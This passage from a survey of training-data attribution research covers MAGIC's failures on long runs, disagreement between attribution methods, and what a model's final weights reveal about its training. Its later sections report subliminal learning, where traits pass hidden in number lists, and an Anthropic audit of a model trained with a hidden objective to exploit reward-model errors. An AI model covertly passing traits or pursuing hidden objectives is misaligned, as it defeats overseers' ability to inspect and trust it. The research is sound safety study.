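The last column assumes that the gradient starts with a length of 1 and that the calculation uses ordinary 32-bit numbers, which can't exceed about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The calculation runs backwards through training, so it fails for the earliest steps. At 0.5% growth, the first 42% of the steps would have no usable scores. In the actual run, 44.7% of the blocks had none.

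A number format with a wider range would prevent the overflow but wouldn't make the scores useful. Removing a block can't change the loss by anything like a factor of 10⁶⁶. A derivative that large describes only the effect of extremely small changes, and removing a block is a much larger change.

Lee and colleagues also tried clipping, which shortens the carried gradient whenever it gets too long. This made all the scores finite, but the LDS was only 0.217 for one random seed and 0.168 for another. Each figure comes from 12 retraining runs, which are too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.2 from zero but enough to show that a true correlation above 0.9 is very unlikely.

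They then tried to smooth the training itself. Adding 10⁻⁴ or more to v before taking its square root left the model unable to solve any of the test problems. With two other changes, the model still learned arithmetic, but no version that did so gave stable scores for the full run.

### Shorter windows

MAGIC worked much better on short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints of the 152-million-parameter model, trained each for another 100 steps on new text, and applied MAGIC to only those steps. They repeated the 100 steps from each checkpoint 48 times, leaving out a different random 1% of the blocks each time.

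| Stage | Problems solved at the start (of 200) | Median LDS | Range over eight queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the skill | 0 | 0.991 | 0.980–0.995 |
| Skill appearing | 17 | 0.863 | 0.777–0.960 |
| Skill forming | 89 | 0.992 | 0.983–0.996 |
| Skill present | 174 | 0.991 | 0.985–0.994 |

Leaving out 1% of the blocks typically changed the loss by only 0.08% to 1.1%. MAGIC predicted these small differences well, even before the model could solve a single problem, because the loss was already falling.

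However, the windows used different training settings from the original run. The original run used 64 blocks per step and a gradually falling learning rate, whereas the windows used 512 blocks per step and an almost constant learning rate. The number of solved problems rose by only a few during a window. The results therefore show which blocks would affect the loss if training continued in this particular way from each checkpoint, but not which text the original model learned from when it began to add and then multiply.

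On the smaller model, the method's accuracy fell quickly as the windows grew longer. With 256 blocks per step, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 for 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 and −0.08 for 400. Accumulating errors in the linear approximation are a more likely cause than overflow, which can't explain the drop because growth of 0.5% per step is only about sevenfold over 400 steps. Accuracy was also low with small batches, but these runs usually had more steps, so we can't separate the two effects.

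As a baseline, Lee and colleagues used the dot product of each block's gradient with the query gradient at the start of the window. Its LDS was between −0.08 and 0.10 in four windows of the smaller model, and 0.21 and 0.13 in two windows of the larger one. MAGIC scored 0.57 to 0.99 on the same retraining runs. The baseline ignores the later steps and AdamW's scaling of each parameter, so unrolling may not explain the whole gap. SOURCE would have been a stronger baseline, but it exceeded the 24-hour limit on computing time.

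### What transfers to another run

The scores of individual blocks had almost no value outside the run that produced them. The rankings from two runs were almost uncorrelated, and their top 5% shared about as many blocks as two random selections would. For most training configurations, the scores predicted retraining in the same configuration well, so the disagreement seems to reflect real differences between the runs and not just bad estimates.

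The results for whole families were much more consistent. Lee and colleagues counted how often each family appeared among the most helpful 5% and the most harmful 5% of blocks, then divided that by the family's share of the data. Worked examples made up 12.5% of all blocks, but in the window when the skill first appeared, they made up 33% of the most helpful blocks and 30% of the most harmful. This pattern recurred across seeds and training settings. A family's share is a total over thousands of blocks, so it can be stable even if different blocks rank highest in each run.

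A family that appears often in both groups contains blocks with strong effects in opposite directions, which mostly cancel in the average. Its frequent appearance shows that the loss is sensitive to those blocks, but not whether the model benefits from them. To find out, Lee and colleagues removed whole families and trained for eight passes through the remaining data, with three seeds for each removal.

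| Family removed | Share of most helpful blocks, relative to chance | Share of most harmful blocks, relative to chance | Problems solved afterwards (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64 | 2.43 | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 2.14 | 2.16 | 126 |
| Code traces | 1.39 | 1.41 | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 1.21 | 1.23 | 144 |
| Random blocks | – | – | 148 |

Removing the families with the most helpful blocks hurt the model most. Deleting worked examples left it unable to solve any of the problems. But ranking the families by harmful blocks gives the same order, so someone looking only at that ranking might have concluded that worked examples were the best family to delete.

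Adding up block scores can't predict this result, for the same reason it fails with near-copies. Any one worked example may be replaceable by the others, even if the model needs some of them to learn the skill.

The experiment ranked only four families, which would fall into any given order by chance once in 24 times. Worked examples also use the same format as the test, so removing them may have weakened the model's handling of the format as well as its arithmetic. Format had a large effect in other tests of the same models, where some solved up to 99% of a set of problems in symbols or simple phrases, but none solved more than 2% of the same problems in ordinary English. Primitive facts are better evidence, since they share neither the test's format nor its chained calculations, and removing them still caused the second-largest drop in accuracy. Lee and colleagues also removed some of the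 web text, and accuracy rose to 163, but this removal also increased the share of arithmetic in the data.

### Why MAGIC's original scores were higher

MAGIC's LDS was around 0.96 in the tests by Ilyas and Engstrom, but about 0.2 in the full runs of *MathaMAGICal*. Both deleted a random 1% of the data and repeated a run with the same random choices, so MAGIC was predicting much the same thing in each, and the tests differed mainly in the training.

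The original image classifier trained for 600 steps. Growth of 0.5% per step would enlarge the gradient about 20 times over those steps, which a computer can easily handle. But the length of training can't be the whole explanation, because the small language model's scores had already failed at 400 steps.

Smoothness is a likely second reason. The image classifier used a training procedure that researchers had chosen for its smoothness, and the original language-model tests started from pretrained models. Lee and colleagues instead had to follow a model from random parameters through its earliest steps. They used a little damping in the windows. Without it, the scores were infinite, while adding 10⁻⁶ to v gave an LDS of 0.96. The batch size of about 1,000 images (12 passes through 50,000 images in 600 steps) may also have helped.

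Ilyas and Engstrom never tested MAGIC's scores on a run with a different seed, so the fact that block rankings didn't transfer doesn't contradict the original results either.

The target matters when comparing MAGIC's LDS, which is measured on groups of examples, with the correlations for AdamW-influence, which come from removing one example at a time. Many examples may have almost no effect, which makes them hard to rank. They also contribute little to the effect of a large group, so a method can do well on groups and worse on single examples. Liu and colleagues, several of whom helped develop AdamW-influence, ran both methods on the single-example test, using GPT-2 and 512 short passages. AdamW-influence had a correlation of 0.845 and MAGIC 0.833, so an exact derivative gave no advantage in that run, which lasted only 16 steps.

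### Agreement between methods

When retraining takes too much computation, researchers might try to check a method against other methods instead. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned language models with up to 8 billion parameters. The methods fall into four groups, based on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from another model, or overlapping words. Each method scored 1,000 training documents per model.

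Methods from different groups agreed poorly, and the rankings from gradients and text embeddings were almost unrelated. This pattern was similar across models. Methods within the same group agreed better, but often only moderately. Schoenegger and Roth also examined the documents and found that word overlap often reflected repeated phrases in the prompts, while gradients and embeddings more often grouped documents with similar kinds of answers.

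Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within groups. It was high even between plain gradient similarity and influence functions, although the average correlation between their rankings was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth interpret this to mean that the methods agree about pairs of documents but not about the whole ranking.

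Another possible explanation is that the test fits a separate weight for each query, which can be negative. If one method ranked the documents in exactly the reverse order of the other, a negative weight would flip the order and accuracy would be 100%. Two methods that agree on some queries and reverse each other on others could therefore have high accuracy and an average correlation near zero. Someone using one method in place of the other wouldn't know which queries needed flipping.

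When a substitute that takes less compute is needed, Schoenegger and Roth recommend choosing a method from the same group, for instance to narrow down the candidates before using a more accurate method. But they didn't retrain any models to see which methods were right, and two methods can agree because they make the same mistake. Methods in the same group can also disagree. In *MathaMAGICal*, MAGIC and the gradient dot product both relied on gradients, yet their block rankings correlated at just 0.00 to 0.16, and only MAGIC predicted the retraining results.

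## What the final model cannot show about its training

A finished model's weights determine its output for every input, but different training runs can end at the same weights. An example may have mattered more in one of those runs than in another. We therefore can't work out from the weights alone how the model would have turned out if it had been trained on different data.

A model with one parameter is enough to prove this. Suppose each training step moves θ halfway towards the current example, z:

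θ(new) = θ(old) + 0.5 × (z − θ(old))

The training data are the numbers 1 and 2, and each run uses both once.

| | Order of the data | θ after each step | Final θ without the 2 | Final θ without the 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run starting at 0 | 2, then 1 | 1, 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Run starting at −1 | 1, then 2 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Both runs end at θ = 1. Leaving out the training example 2 lowers the final θ by 0.5 in the run that started at 0 and by 1 in the run that started at −1. Leaving out the example 1 changes nothing in the run from 0 but lowers the final θ by 0.5 in the run from −1. A method that receives only the final θ has to give the same answer for both runs, so it must be wrong about at least one of them. For the example 2, the estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 0.75, which is off by 0.25 in both runs. Giving the method the training data and the update rule as well doesn't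 help, because both runs used the same ones.

We can arrange this coincidence for any final value by running the rule backwards to find a starting point for each order. Two real runs of a large network would almost never end at exactly the same weights, so in principle the weights might contain enough information to identify the run. In the example, knowing that training started at 0 would be enough to identify the order, since the order 1, 2 would then have ended at 1.25. But a run with a million examples has far too many possible orders to try.

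### What each kind of record adds

Someone who has only a model's weights can run the model on any input, change its internal components and calculate its gradient on any text. Sometimes this reveals part of the training data, for instance when the model recites a long passage word for word. But it is usually hard to tell even whether a particular text was in the training set. Biderman and colleagues cite tests on the Pythia language models in which attempts to do this barely beat random guessing. The training set was huge, the models had seen most texts about once, and the texts inside and outside the set were often similar.

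Researchers who have the training data as well as the final model can search the data for relevant documents and rank the examples with influence functions. If they also know the training procedure, they can retrain without an example, which shows how that example affects a typical new model but not how it affected this one. For a model trained in stages, they also need to know which data was used in each stage. This information helped SOURCE beat influence functions in its two-stage tests.

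To find out what an example did in a particular training run, researchers need the run's trajectory: the initial parameters, the order of the data, the learning rates and the optimizer's running averages, or enough of these to reproduce the run. One checkpoint is a poor substitute, as the gradient baseline's weak results in *MathaMAGICal* showed.

### The case for studying training

Biderman and colleagues argue that AI researchers should treat models as snapshots of a process rather than as fixed objects, as they do now. They criticize developers for waiting until a model produces bad output and then patching it. For example, when OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which made the pictures more varied but left the model as biased as before.

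Neurons that respond to only one class of image are a stronger example. Experiments on finished networks showed that these neurons harm performance, although they had seemed a promising way to understand networks because each appeared to have a clear meaning. It took a later study of training to explain why they exist. The study found that they are left over from an early stage of learning.

A network's initial weights can help test interpretability tools, some of which produce plausible explanations even for untrained networks with random weights. Two examples from Biderman and colleagues are saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that affect the output, and sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into simpler features. If a tool gives similar results before and after training, those results probably reflect the input data or the tool itself rather than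 what the network learned.

Researchers have proposed three abilities as signs of progress in understanding training: predicting a model's properties before training ends, changing course when a run goes wrong, and designing a training procedure that reliably produces the properties we want. They can already predict a language model's loss from its size and the amount of computation used to train it. They have also made some progress on memorization. The Pythia researchers guessed that models would be more likely to memorize text seen late in training. Their first experiments found that the order of the training data made no difference, but later work with better methods supported the guess.

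It is harder to predict which particular passages a model will memorize. A partly trained copy of the same model is a better predictor than a smaller, fully trained model, which suggests that the training trajectory contains information that cannot be found by comparing finished models. But neither works well enough, and Biderman and colleagues describe the problem as unsolved.

### An effect that the text doesn't explain

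In subliminal learning, a language model picks up a trait from data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported this in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
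3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on numbers produced by teacher models. It chose cats in 3.1% of its answers before fine-tuning, 2.9% after training on numbers from an ordinary teacher, and 91.1% after training on numbers from a teacher that favored cats.

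Nobody could find the cause by looking for documents about cats, because there aren't any. Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the starting weights that the teacher and student shared. They proved that if the two models start from the same weights and the teacher takes one small training step, then a small step by the student to imitate the teacher on any input can't move the student against the teacher's change.

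The proof is short when we use squared error and a single output. Let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher's parameters, and let J be the gradient of the output that the student will imitate. The models started out identical, so their outputs now differ by about J · Δ. A step of SGD to reduce this difference changes the student's parameters by

student's step ≈ η × (J · Δ) × J

The dot product of this step with the teacher's change is

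Δ · (student's step) ≈ η × (J · Δ)²

A square is never negative, so the student moves either partly in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it. If Δ came from one gradient step on the loss for a trait, then to first order the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a model has two parameters. Its preference for cats depends only on the first, while its number output depends equally on both, so J = (1, 1). Training the teacher to prefer cats raises its first parameter by 0.2, which also raises its number output by 0.2. If the student imitates that output with a learning rate of 0.5, its parameters change by 0.5 × 0.2 × (1, 1) = (0.1, 0.1). The student's preference for cats therefore rises by half as much as the teacher's, although the student trained only on numbers.

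A student with different initial weights might start with a number output 0.5 above the teacher's. Training it to imitate the teacher would then lower both of its parameters by 0.25 and reduce its preference for cats. Most of the difference between the two models' outputs would be unrelated to what the teacher had learned.

Li, Ying and colleagues reach a similar result from Ren and Sutherland's formula for a single training step. In their version, the kernel K connects the outputs the student trains on to the outputs researchers test, through the layers both sets share.

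### From one step to a whole run

The theorem covers only a single step and, as Chauhan and Shah note in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, requires the teacher's learning rate to be small. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the same explanation works for a run of about 300 steps.

One experiment used a small network with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. One copy of the network, the teacher, learned to classify MNIST digits using only the ten digit outputs. A second copy, the student, started from the same initial weights and was trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student then classified real digits with an average accuracy of 55% over 100 runs, with a range of 26% to 76%. Guessing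 would give about 10%.

At each step of the student's training, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient it used to imitate the extra outputs with the gradient that would have taught it to classify digits. The two pointed slightly the same way on 78% of the steps. Their average cosine similarity was 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. When the researchers removed the part of each step that pointed in the digit gradient's direction, the student matched the extra outputs as well as before, but its digit accuracy fell to 10%. The student had therefore learned to recognise digits from many small overlaps between the two gradients.

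Liminal training is designed to prevent subliminal learning by keeping the student's outputs close to their original values early in training. It weakened the agreement for a while, but the student still reached 49% accuracy.

The initial weights mattered, as the theorem predicts. In the version of this experiment by Li, Ying and colleagues, the student reached 75% accuracy when it shared the teacher's initial weights and 9.5% when it didn't. The noise images were of the same kind in both cases, so the data alone can't explain the difference.

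### How much the shared weights matter in language models

For language models, the evidence is more mixed. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned students on numbers from teachers that differed from the students in various ways. The table shows how many students ended with a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any student trained on ordinary numbers. It also shows the median rise in the animal's probability among those students, in percentage points.

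| What teacher and student share | Pythia, students above all controls | Pythia, median rise | OLMo, students above all controls | OLMo, median rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (same pretrained model) | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Initial weights, but not data order (Pythia) or text collection (OLMo) | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Data order (Pythia) or text collection (OLMo), but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
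| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

The effect was much stronger when the teacher and student came from the same pretrained model, but it occurred in every row. Sharing initial weights (the random weights before pretraining) made a clear difference for Pythia but not for OLMo. The theorem requires the student to start from the weights the teacher had just before it learned the trait, which is true only in the top row. The theorem neither explains nor rules out transfer in the other rows.

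Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token had no consistent advantage when they started from the same pretrained model as the teacher. The signal is less well hidden in this setup because the probabilities include those of animal names. Removing these names from the loss sharply reduced the effect.

The numbers also contain a statistical trace. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the biased teacher's lists, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. The new lists produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. In earlier experiments on larger models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains this by comparing the teacher to a random network, which scrambles the link between a preference and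 the numbers it affects. By this account, only a student with the same internal structure could recover the preference from the numbers. So someone might notice that the numbers are unusual but couldn't tell that the teacher prefers cats.

The same lists can also affect checkpoints of one model differently. Tang and colleagues made a biased teacher from a Pythia checkpoint at 85,000 steps of pretraining, then trained students from several checkpoints on the teacher's numbers. Students from later checkpoints picked up a stronger preference than the student from the 85,000-step checkpoint, even though the teacher was made from that same checkpoint.

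Researchers disagree about which fine-tuning methods produce the effect. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they updated all the weights instead of using LoRA. It usually also disappeared when the student's system prompt differed between training and testing. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect needed an adaptive optimizer such as Adam. Tang and colleagues produced it in a small Pythia model without LoRA or an adaptive optimizer, using plain SGD with a much higher learning rate. Whichever explanation is right, the effect of the number lists depends on how the student is trained, which is not recorded in the lists.

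Blank and colleagues averaged the difference between the student's internal activations and those of the original model. Adding the resulting vector to the original model's activations made that model prefer the teacher's animal, and reversing the student's change along the vector removed more than half of the student's preference. So they could find the preference in the finished student, but they needed the original model to do it. The vector also doesn't show that the preference came from lists of numbers.

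Testing a model's behaviour shows even less about its training than inspecting its weights. Tang and colleagues trained teacher models on documents that stated a preference for bears, placing the statement at the end for some teachers and at the beginning for others. Both groups preferred bears about equally in tests, but the teachers trained with the statement at the beginning passed on much less of the preference to their students. The teachers' answers about bears did not predict this difference, but a better inspection of their weights might have, since the weights differed.

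### What training data added to an audit

Training data can help investigators even if they never calculate an example's influence. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective. It learned to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Four teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three found it, using methods that included behavioural tests, sparse autoencoders and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which had access to neither the weights nor the training data, didn't find it.

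This suggests that greater access helps, but we can't tell how much the data contributed, because the three successful teams also had the weights. The audit didn't simulate training either. A document that describes the hidden objective is a good clue to the objective's origin, but finding it doesn't establish whether the model would have developed the objective without it.

### When the weights are enough

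For some purposes, a model's training history doesn't matter. The two runs at the start of this section produce models that will always make identical predictions. If we could prove from the weights that a model behaves safely on every input, knowing how it was trained would add nothing to the proof. Nobody can do this for a large language model, so its history can suggest what to test, though running the tests requires only the finished model.

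Records of training are also often missing. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) notes that many people use models downloaded from sites such as Hugging Face. The developers may not have published their checkpoints or training code, and even when they have, repeating the training may take too much computation. Published records can also be wrong. Tang and colleagues planned to use a set of Pythia models that supposedly differed in their initial weights, but found that those weights hadn't been generated with different random seeds, so they had to train two new models.

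Another objection, which Biderman and colleagues accept, is that a simulation of training can be accurate without explaining anything. Someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a good training procedure by trying enough of them, and still not know why either works. The multipliers in Simfluence have this problem, and even an exact replay has it to some extent. A replay can show that the loss on a query rises by 0.2 when a certain document is left out, but not what the model learned from that document.

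Biderman and colleagues also discuss the view that developers should reduce harm now with whatever fixes are available instead of waiting for a theory of training. They agree that such fixes are often necessary, but argue that many safety failures keep coming back because the fixes don't remove the causes.

### Measuring sensitivity instead

Wei and colleagues suggest that people with only a finished model should ask a question that they can answer. Instead of asking how much an example contributed to the model, they ask how sensitive the model is to that example now. They measure this by training the model further:

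1. Train the finished model for longer on all the data and record its output on the query.
2. Start again from the finished model and train for the same time without the example.
3. Subtract the first output from the second, which removes the effect of the extra training itself.
4. Repeat this with different random data orders and average the results.

In the one-parameter model, further training starts at θ = 1. One more pass through the data moves θ to 1.5 if the order is 1, 2 and to 1.25 if the order is 2, 1. Without the 2, θ stays at 1, so leaving it out lowers the result by 0.375, averaged over the two orders. This figure is correct for both of the original runs because they produced the same model. It doesn't measure how much the 2 contributed during those runs, which was 0.5 in one and 1 in the other.

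Further training has to be repeated for every example, so Wei and colleagues looked at how well faster methods approximate it. If the parameters hardly move, a linear approximation gives the dot product of the example's and the query's gradients at the final weights. Taking curvature into account gives a damped influence function. Unlike the usual derivation, theirs doesn't assume that training has reached a minimum, and the result has an additional term:

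shift ≈ ε × (H + λI)⁻¹ × [g(i) + H(i) × further shift]

H(i) is the Hessian of the loss on example i, and the further shift is how far the parameters would move if training continued on all the data. The sum in brackets is roughly the example's gradient after that move. Standard influence functions leave out the second term, and Wei and colleagues also left it out in their main experiments to match existing methods.

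They tested the approximations on small networks for four tabular datasets, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and a language model fine-tuned to recognise positive and negative sentiment. For each, they left out 50 or 100 training examples one at a time and repeated the further training with 100 random data orders.

Gradient dot products were among the best approximations of further training at first, but usually got worse as that training continued. Most influence-function methods declined less, but none approximated further training as well as the dot products did at their best. This fits SOURCE's formula, in which curvature matters more as the number of steps grows.

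All the methods did much worse on the image and language models than on the tabular data. Averaging the results of further training over more data orders brought them closer to the estimates, with most of the improvement coming from the first 10 or 20 orders. Wei and colleagues leave open how long further training should last when measuring sensitivity. The length matters because the best method for a short period may not be the best for a long one.

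## Linking training examples to internal mechanisms

Attribution can identify the training examples that led to a behaviour, and interpretability can identify a component of the network and what it computes. A full explanation would show that certain examples formed a component and that this component produces the behaviour.

In language models, the components are often attention heads. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, keeps a vector of numbers for each token, and an attention head moves information from one token's vector to another's. Each head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine how strongly each token attends to the others, and the value and output matrices determine what information moves between them.

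An induction head copies from earlier text. If "Lake Como" has already appeared, then at the next "Lake" the head attends to the earlier "Como" and raises the logit for that word. Its circuit, the set of components that together do the copying, also includes a previous-token head, which attends from each token to the one before it. At the first "Como", the previous-token head adds the information that "Lake" came just before, and the induction head uses this to find the word to copy.

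### Gradual change before a sudden rise

Sometimes a network fits its training examples perfectly but only much later, and quite suddenly, begins to answer new ones correctly. Researchers call this grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied it in a one-layer transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113, where totals above 112 wrap around, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon solved every training problem but few of the others. After around 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%.

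They then worked out the finished network's algorithm. It turns each number into an angle by multiplying it by 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. For inputs a and b, it scores each possible answer c by

cos(2πk × (a + b − c) / 113)

This equals 1 when c is correct. A single frequency isn't enough to identify the correct answer, because with k = 14 an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. The network mainly used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If we add their scores with equal weight, the correct answer gets 5 and the one that is wrong by 8 gets only 1.40. Removing these five frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

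Nanda and colleagues used the five key frequencies to measure the network's progress at earlier points in training. They computed restricted loss by keeping only these frequencies, which shows how well the algorithm would do alone. They computed excluded loss by removing only these frequencies, which shows how well the network does without the algorithm. Both measures changed steadily before the accuracy jumped.

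The measures divide training into three phases. The network first memorises the training problems, then gradually forms the circuit for the general algorithm. In the last phase, called cleanup, weight decay removes the memorised solution. Accuracy jumps during cleanup because, according to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), noise from the memorised solution interferes with the algorithm's output until then. Nanda and colleagues also found that grokking did not occur without regularisation, which is evidence for the role of weight decay that doesn't depend on the measures.

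Researchers learned what to look for during training by analyzing the final model. They could not have calculated the two measures without first knowing which frequencies mattered, and accuracy alone would have suggested that the network made no progress for thousands of steps. But the measures are specific to this task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that different measures track grokking in modular addition and multiplication. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that even for addition, changing the training settings can produce a different circuit. The measures also describe the combined effect of the training set without showing how much each problem contributed.

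### Dividing a prediction among examples, parameters and steps

Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, divide it in this way. Their method starts from an exact version of the one-step formula:

change in prediction = (average gradient of the prediction along the step) · (change in the parameters)

The same equation works for the loss, and it corrects the one-step formula's error on the bus model's first step, which moves θ from 0 to 4. During this step, the gradient of the loss on a 6-minute query changes from −6 to −2, with an average of −4. Multiplying this average by the step of 4 gives the true change in loss, −16.

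Apart from weight decay, the change in the parameters can then be divided among the training examples, because every gradient in AdamW's running average comes from known examples. Adding up all the steps gives

final prediction = initial prediction − sum of (average gradient × example's part of the update) − the corresponding sum for weight decay

The first sum, which has a separate term for each example, parameter and step, is the exact path kernel. Earlier researchers derived it for simple gradient descent, and Eichin and colleagues extended it to AdamW. Like the neural tangent kernel, the path kernel compares gradients, but it adds up the comparisons over the whole training run.

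In the bus model with a parameter for rain, one step on a rainy day raised both parameters by 1 and the rainy-day prediction by 2. ExPLAIND would credit that day with a rise of 1 through each parameter. We can add up these credits over all the examples to see how much a layer contributed, or over all the parameters to see how much an example contributed.

Eichin and colleagues checked the sums on three small networks, estimating each average gradient from 100 points along the step. The sums reproduced every classification decision of the original networks. With 10 points, they reproduced 75% of the decisions of a transformer trained on modular addition. This test confirms that the calculation is accurate, but it doesn't show that each term measures a causal effect, because many ways of dividing a prediction would give the same total.

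Two other tests are more informative. In a network trained on MNIST, keeping only the highest-scoring parameters and setting the rest to zero worked about as well as an established pruning method that retrains the network after each round. With 70% to 99% of the parameters removed, the outputs stayed closer to the original network's than that method's did. The scores for training examples predicted the effects of retraining poorly, with an LDS of 0.06 on images of cats and dogs, compared with 0.05 for both TracIn and TRAK.

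Eichin and colleagues say ExPLAIND's scores are not causal. One reason is that ExPLAIND, like ideal TracIn, ignores how later examples would have compensated for a missing one. Another is that it treats v as given, although each example helps determine v.

Eichin and colleagues nevertheless used the scores to form hypotheses about grokking, then tested those hypotheses separately. In their modular-addition transformer, the last layer (the decoder) had the most influence during memorisation. Influence then rose in the attention and middle layers, and later in the first layer (the embedding), which turns each number into a vector. They infer that the middle layers developed a useful representation first and the outer layers then aligned with it. This interpretation adds detail to the cleanup phase that Nanda and colleagues described.

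Researchers copied the attention layer and the next layer from a fully trained network into a new one and left the other weights random. The new network learned to solve unseen problems within 200 steps, without the usual period of memorisation. Copying the fully trained outer layers into a partly trained network raised that network's accuracy by more than 15%. These experiments show that the middle layers matter, but not which training problems formed them.

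The scores suggest how training problems act through the decoder. After memorisation, a training problem's influence on a test problem began to follow a repeating pattern based on the two problems' answers modulo 113. Nobody has tested whether this pattern predicts the effect of removing training problems.

The method often requires nearly as much computation as a full training run, so Eichin and colleagues simplified it for EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. They had 37 checkpoints but not the original sequence of data. At each checkpoint, they took one training step on the same new batch of text in 35 languages, then divided the resulting change in loss on other text among the parameters. The average change was −0.000605, and the parameters' shares added up to the change to within about 0.00000004.

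Until about step 60,000, most of the improvement came through MLP layers. After that, attention layers and layers closer to the input became relatively more important. These results show where the model would have changed if it had trained on that batch at each checkpoint. They don't divide the improvement among individual texts or reconstruct the thousands of steps between checkpoints.

### Tracing induction heads to training data

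Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, connect individual texts to a chosen component and then retrain to test the connection. They use an influence function with two changes. They replace the query loss with a score for what the component does, and they use only the component's own weights:

change in the head's score from extra weight on example i ≈ −g(score) · H⁻¹ g(i)

An induction head's score is how much its output raises the logit of the token it should copy, measured on repeated sequences of random tokens. A previous-token head's score is its average attention to the preceding token.

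Suppose a head has two weights, the curvature is 1 in both directions, and the gradient of the head's score is (2, 0). An example whose loss gradient is (−0.5, 3) has an influence of −(2 × −0.5 + 0 × 3) = 1, so it raises the score. Its large effect on the second weight adds nothing to the influence because the score doesn't depend on that weight.

Using only the head's own weights makes the calculation faster but leaves out indirect effects. For example, a text could help an induction head by improving the previous-token head in the same circuit. The head is also still forming when Chen, Luo and Pan measure influence, so the model is far from the minimum that influence functions assume. Their evidence therefore depends heavily on retraining.

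They trained four Pythia models, with 14 million to 160 million parameters, and saved frequent checkpoints while the heads formed. For the smallest model, they scored all 1,024,000 training sequences from steps 1,000 to 1,999 and selected the 100,000 with the highest scores. They then retrained with the original settings, data order and random seed, either ignoring the gradients from the selected sequences or inserting extra copies of those sequences. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of random sequences.

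Ignoring the selected sequences delayed or weakened both induction heads and previous-token heads, while extra copies made them form sooner. Ignoring or copying the random sequences had almost no effect.

The texts with the most influence on induction heads were highly repetitive. They included LaTeX, XML, program code, database entries and even long runs of meaningless characters. Repetition is a plausible cause, since induction heads copy repeated text, but it doesn't explain the whole effect. The selected texts still had a stronger effect when Chen, Luo and Pan compared them with a stricter control, matched for repeated word sequences, subject area and unpredictability.

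These experiments are good evidence that the data affected how fast the heads formed. Chen, Luo and Pan call the selected texts necessary and sufficient, but the heads eventually reached similar scores with or without them. The heads also kept developing when the researchers ignored 95% of the sequences during the period studied. The most influential texts were spread evenly through that period, and texts from earlier or later stages worked about as well as those from the sharpest rise. Chen, Luo and Pan conclude that induction heads form through steady accumulation, which the selected texts can speed up.

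### From a head to a behaviour

Chen, Luo and Pan also investigated whether induction heads cause in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its later predictions. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token minus the average loss on the first 50, so a more negative score means the model makes better use of the context. When they changed the training data, induction heads and in-context learning strengthened or weakened together.

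They describe this as causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, but acknowledge that something else could affect both the heads and in-context learning. Repetitive text might improve in-context learning through other components. If adding repetitive text improved the in-context score by 0.10, but still improved it by 0.08 when researchers prevented induction heads from forming, most of the effect would not depend on those heads. The published experiments don't include this comparison.

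Chen, Luo and Pan tested one head's role in copying more directly. They gave the smallest model sequences of three random tokens followed by the first two again. Disabling the head lowered the logit of the correct third token, and this drop followed the head's development during training. The head therefore contributes to copying in the trained model, but the test covers only a narrow form of in-context learning.

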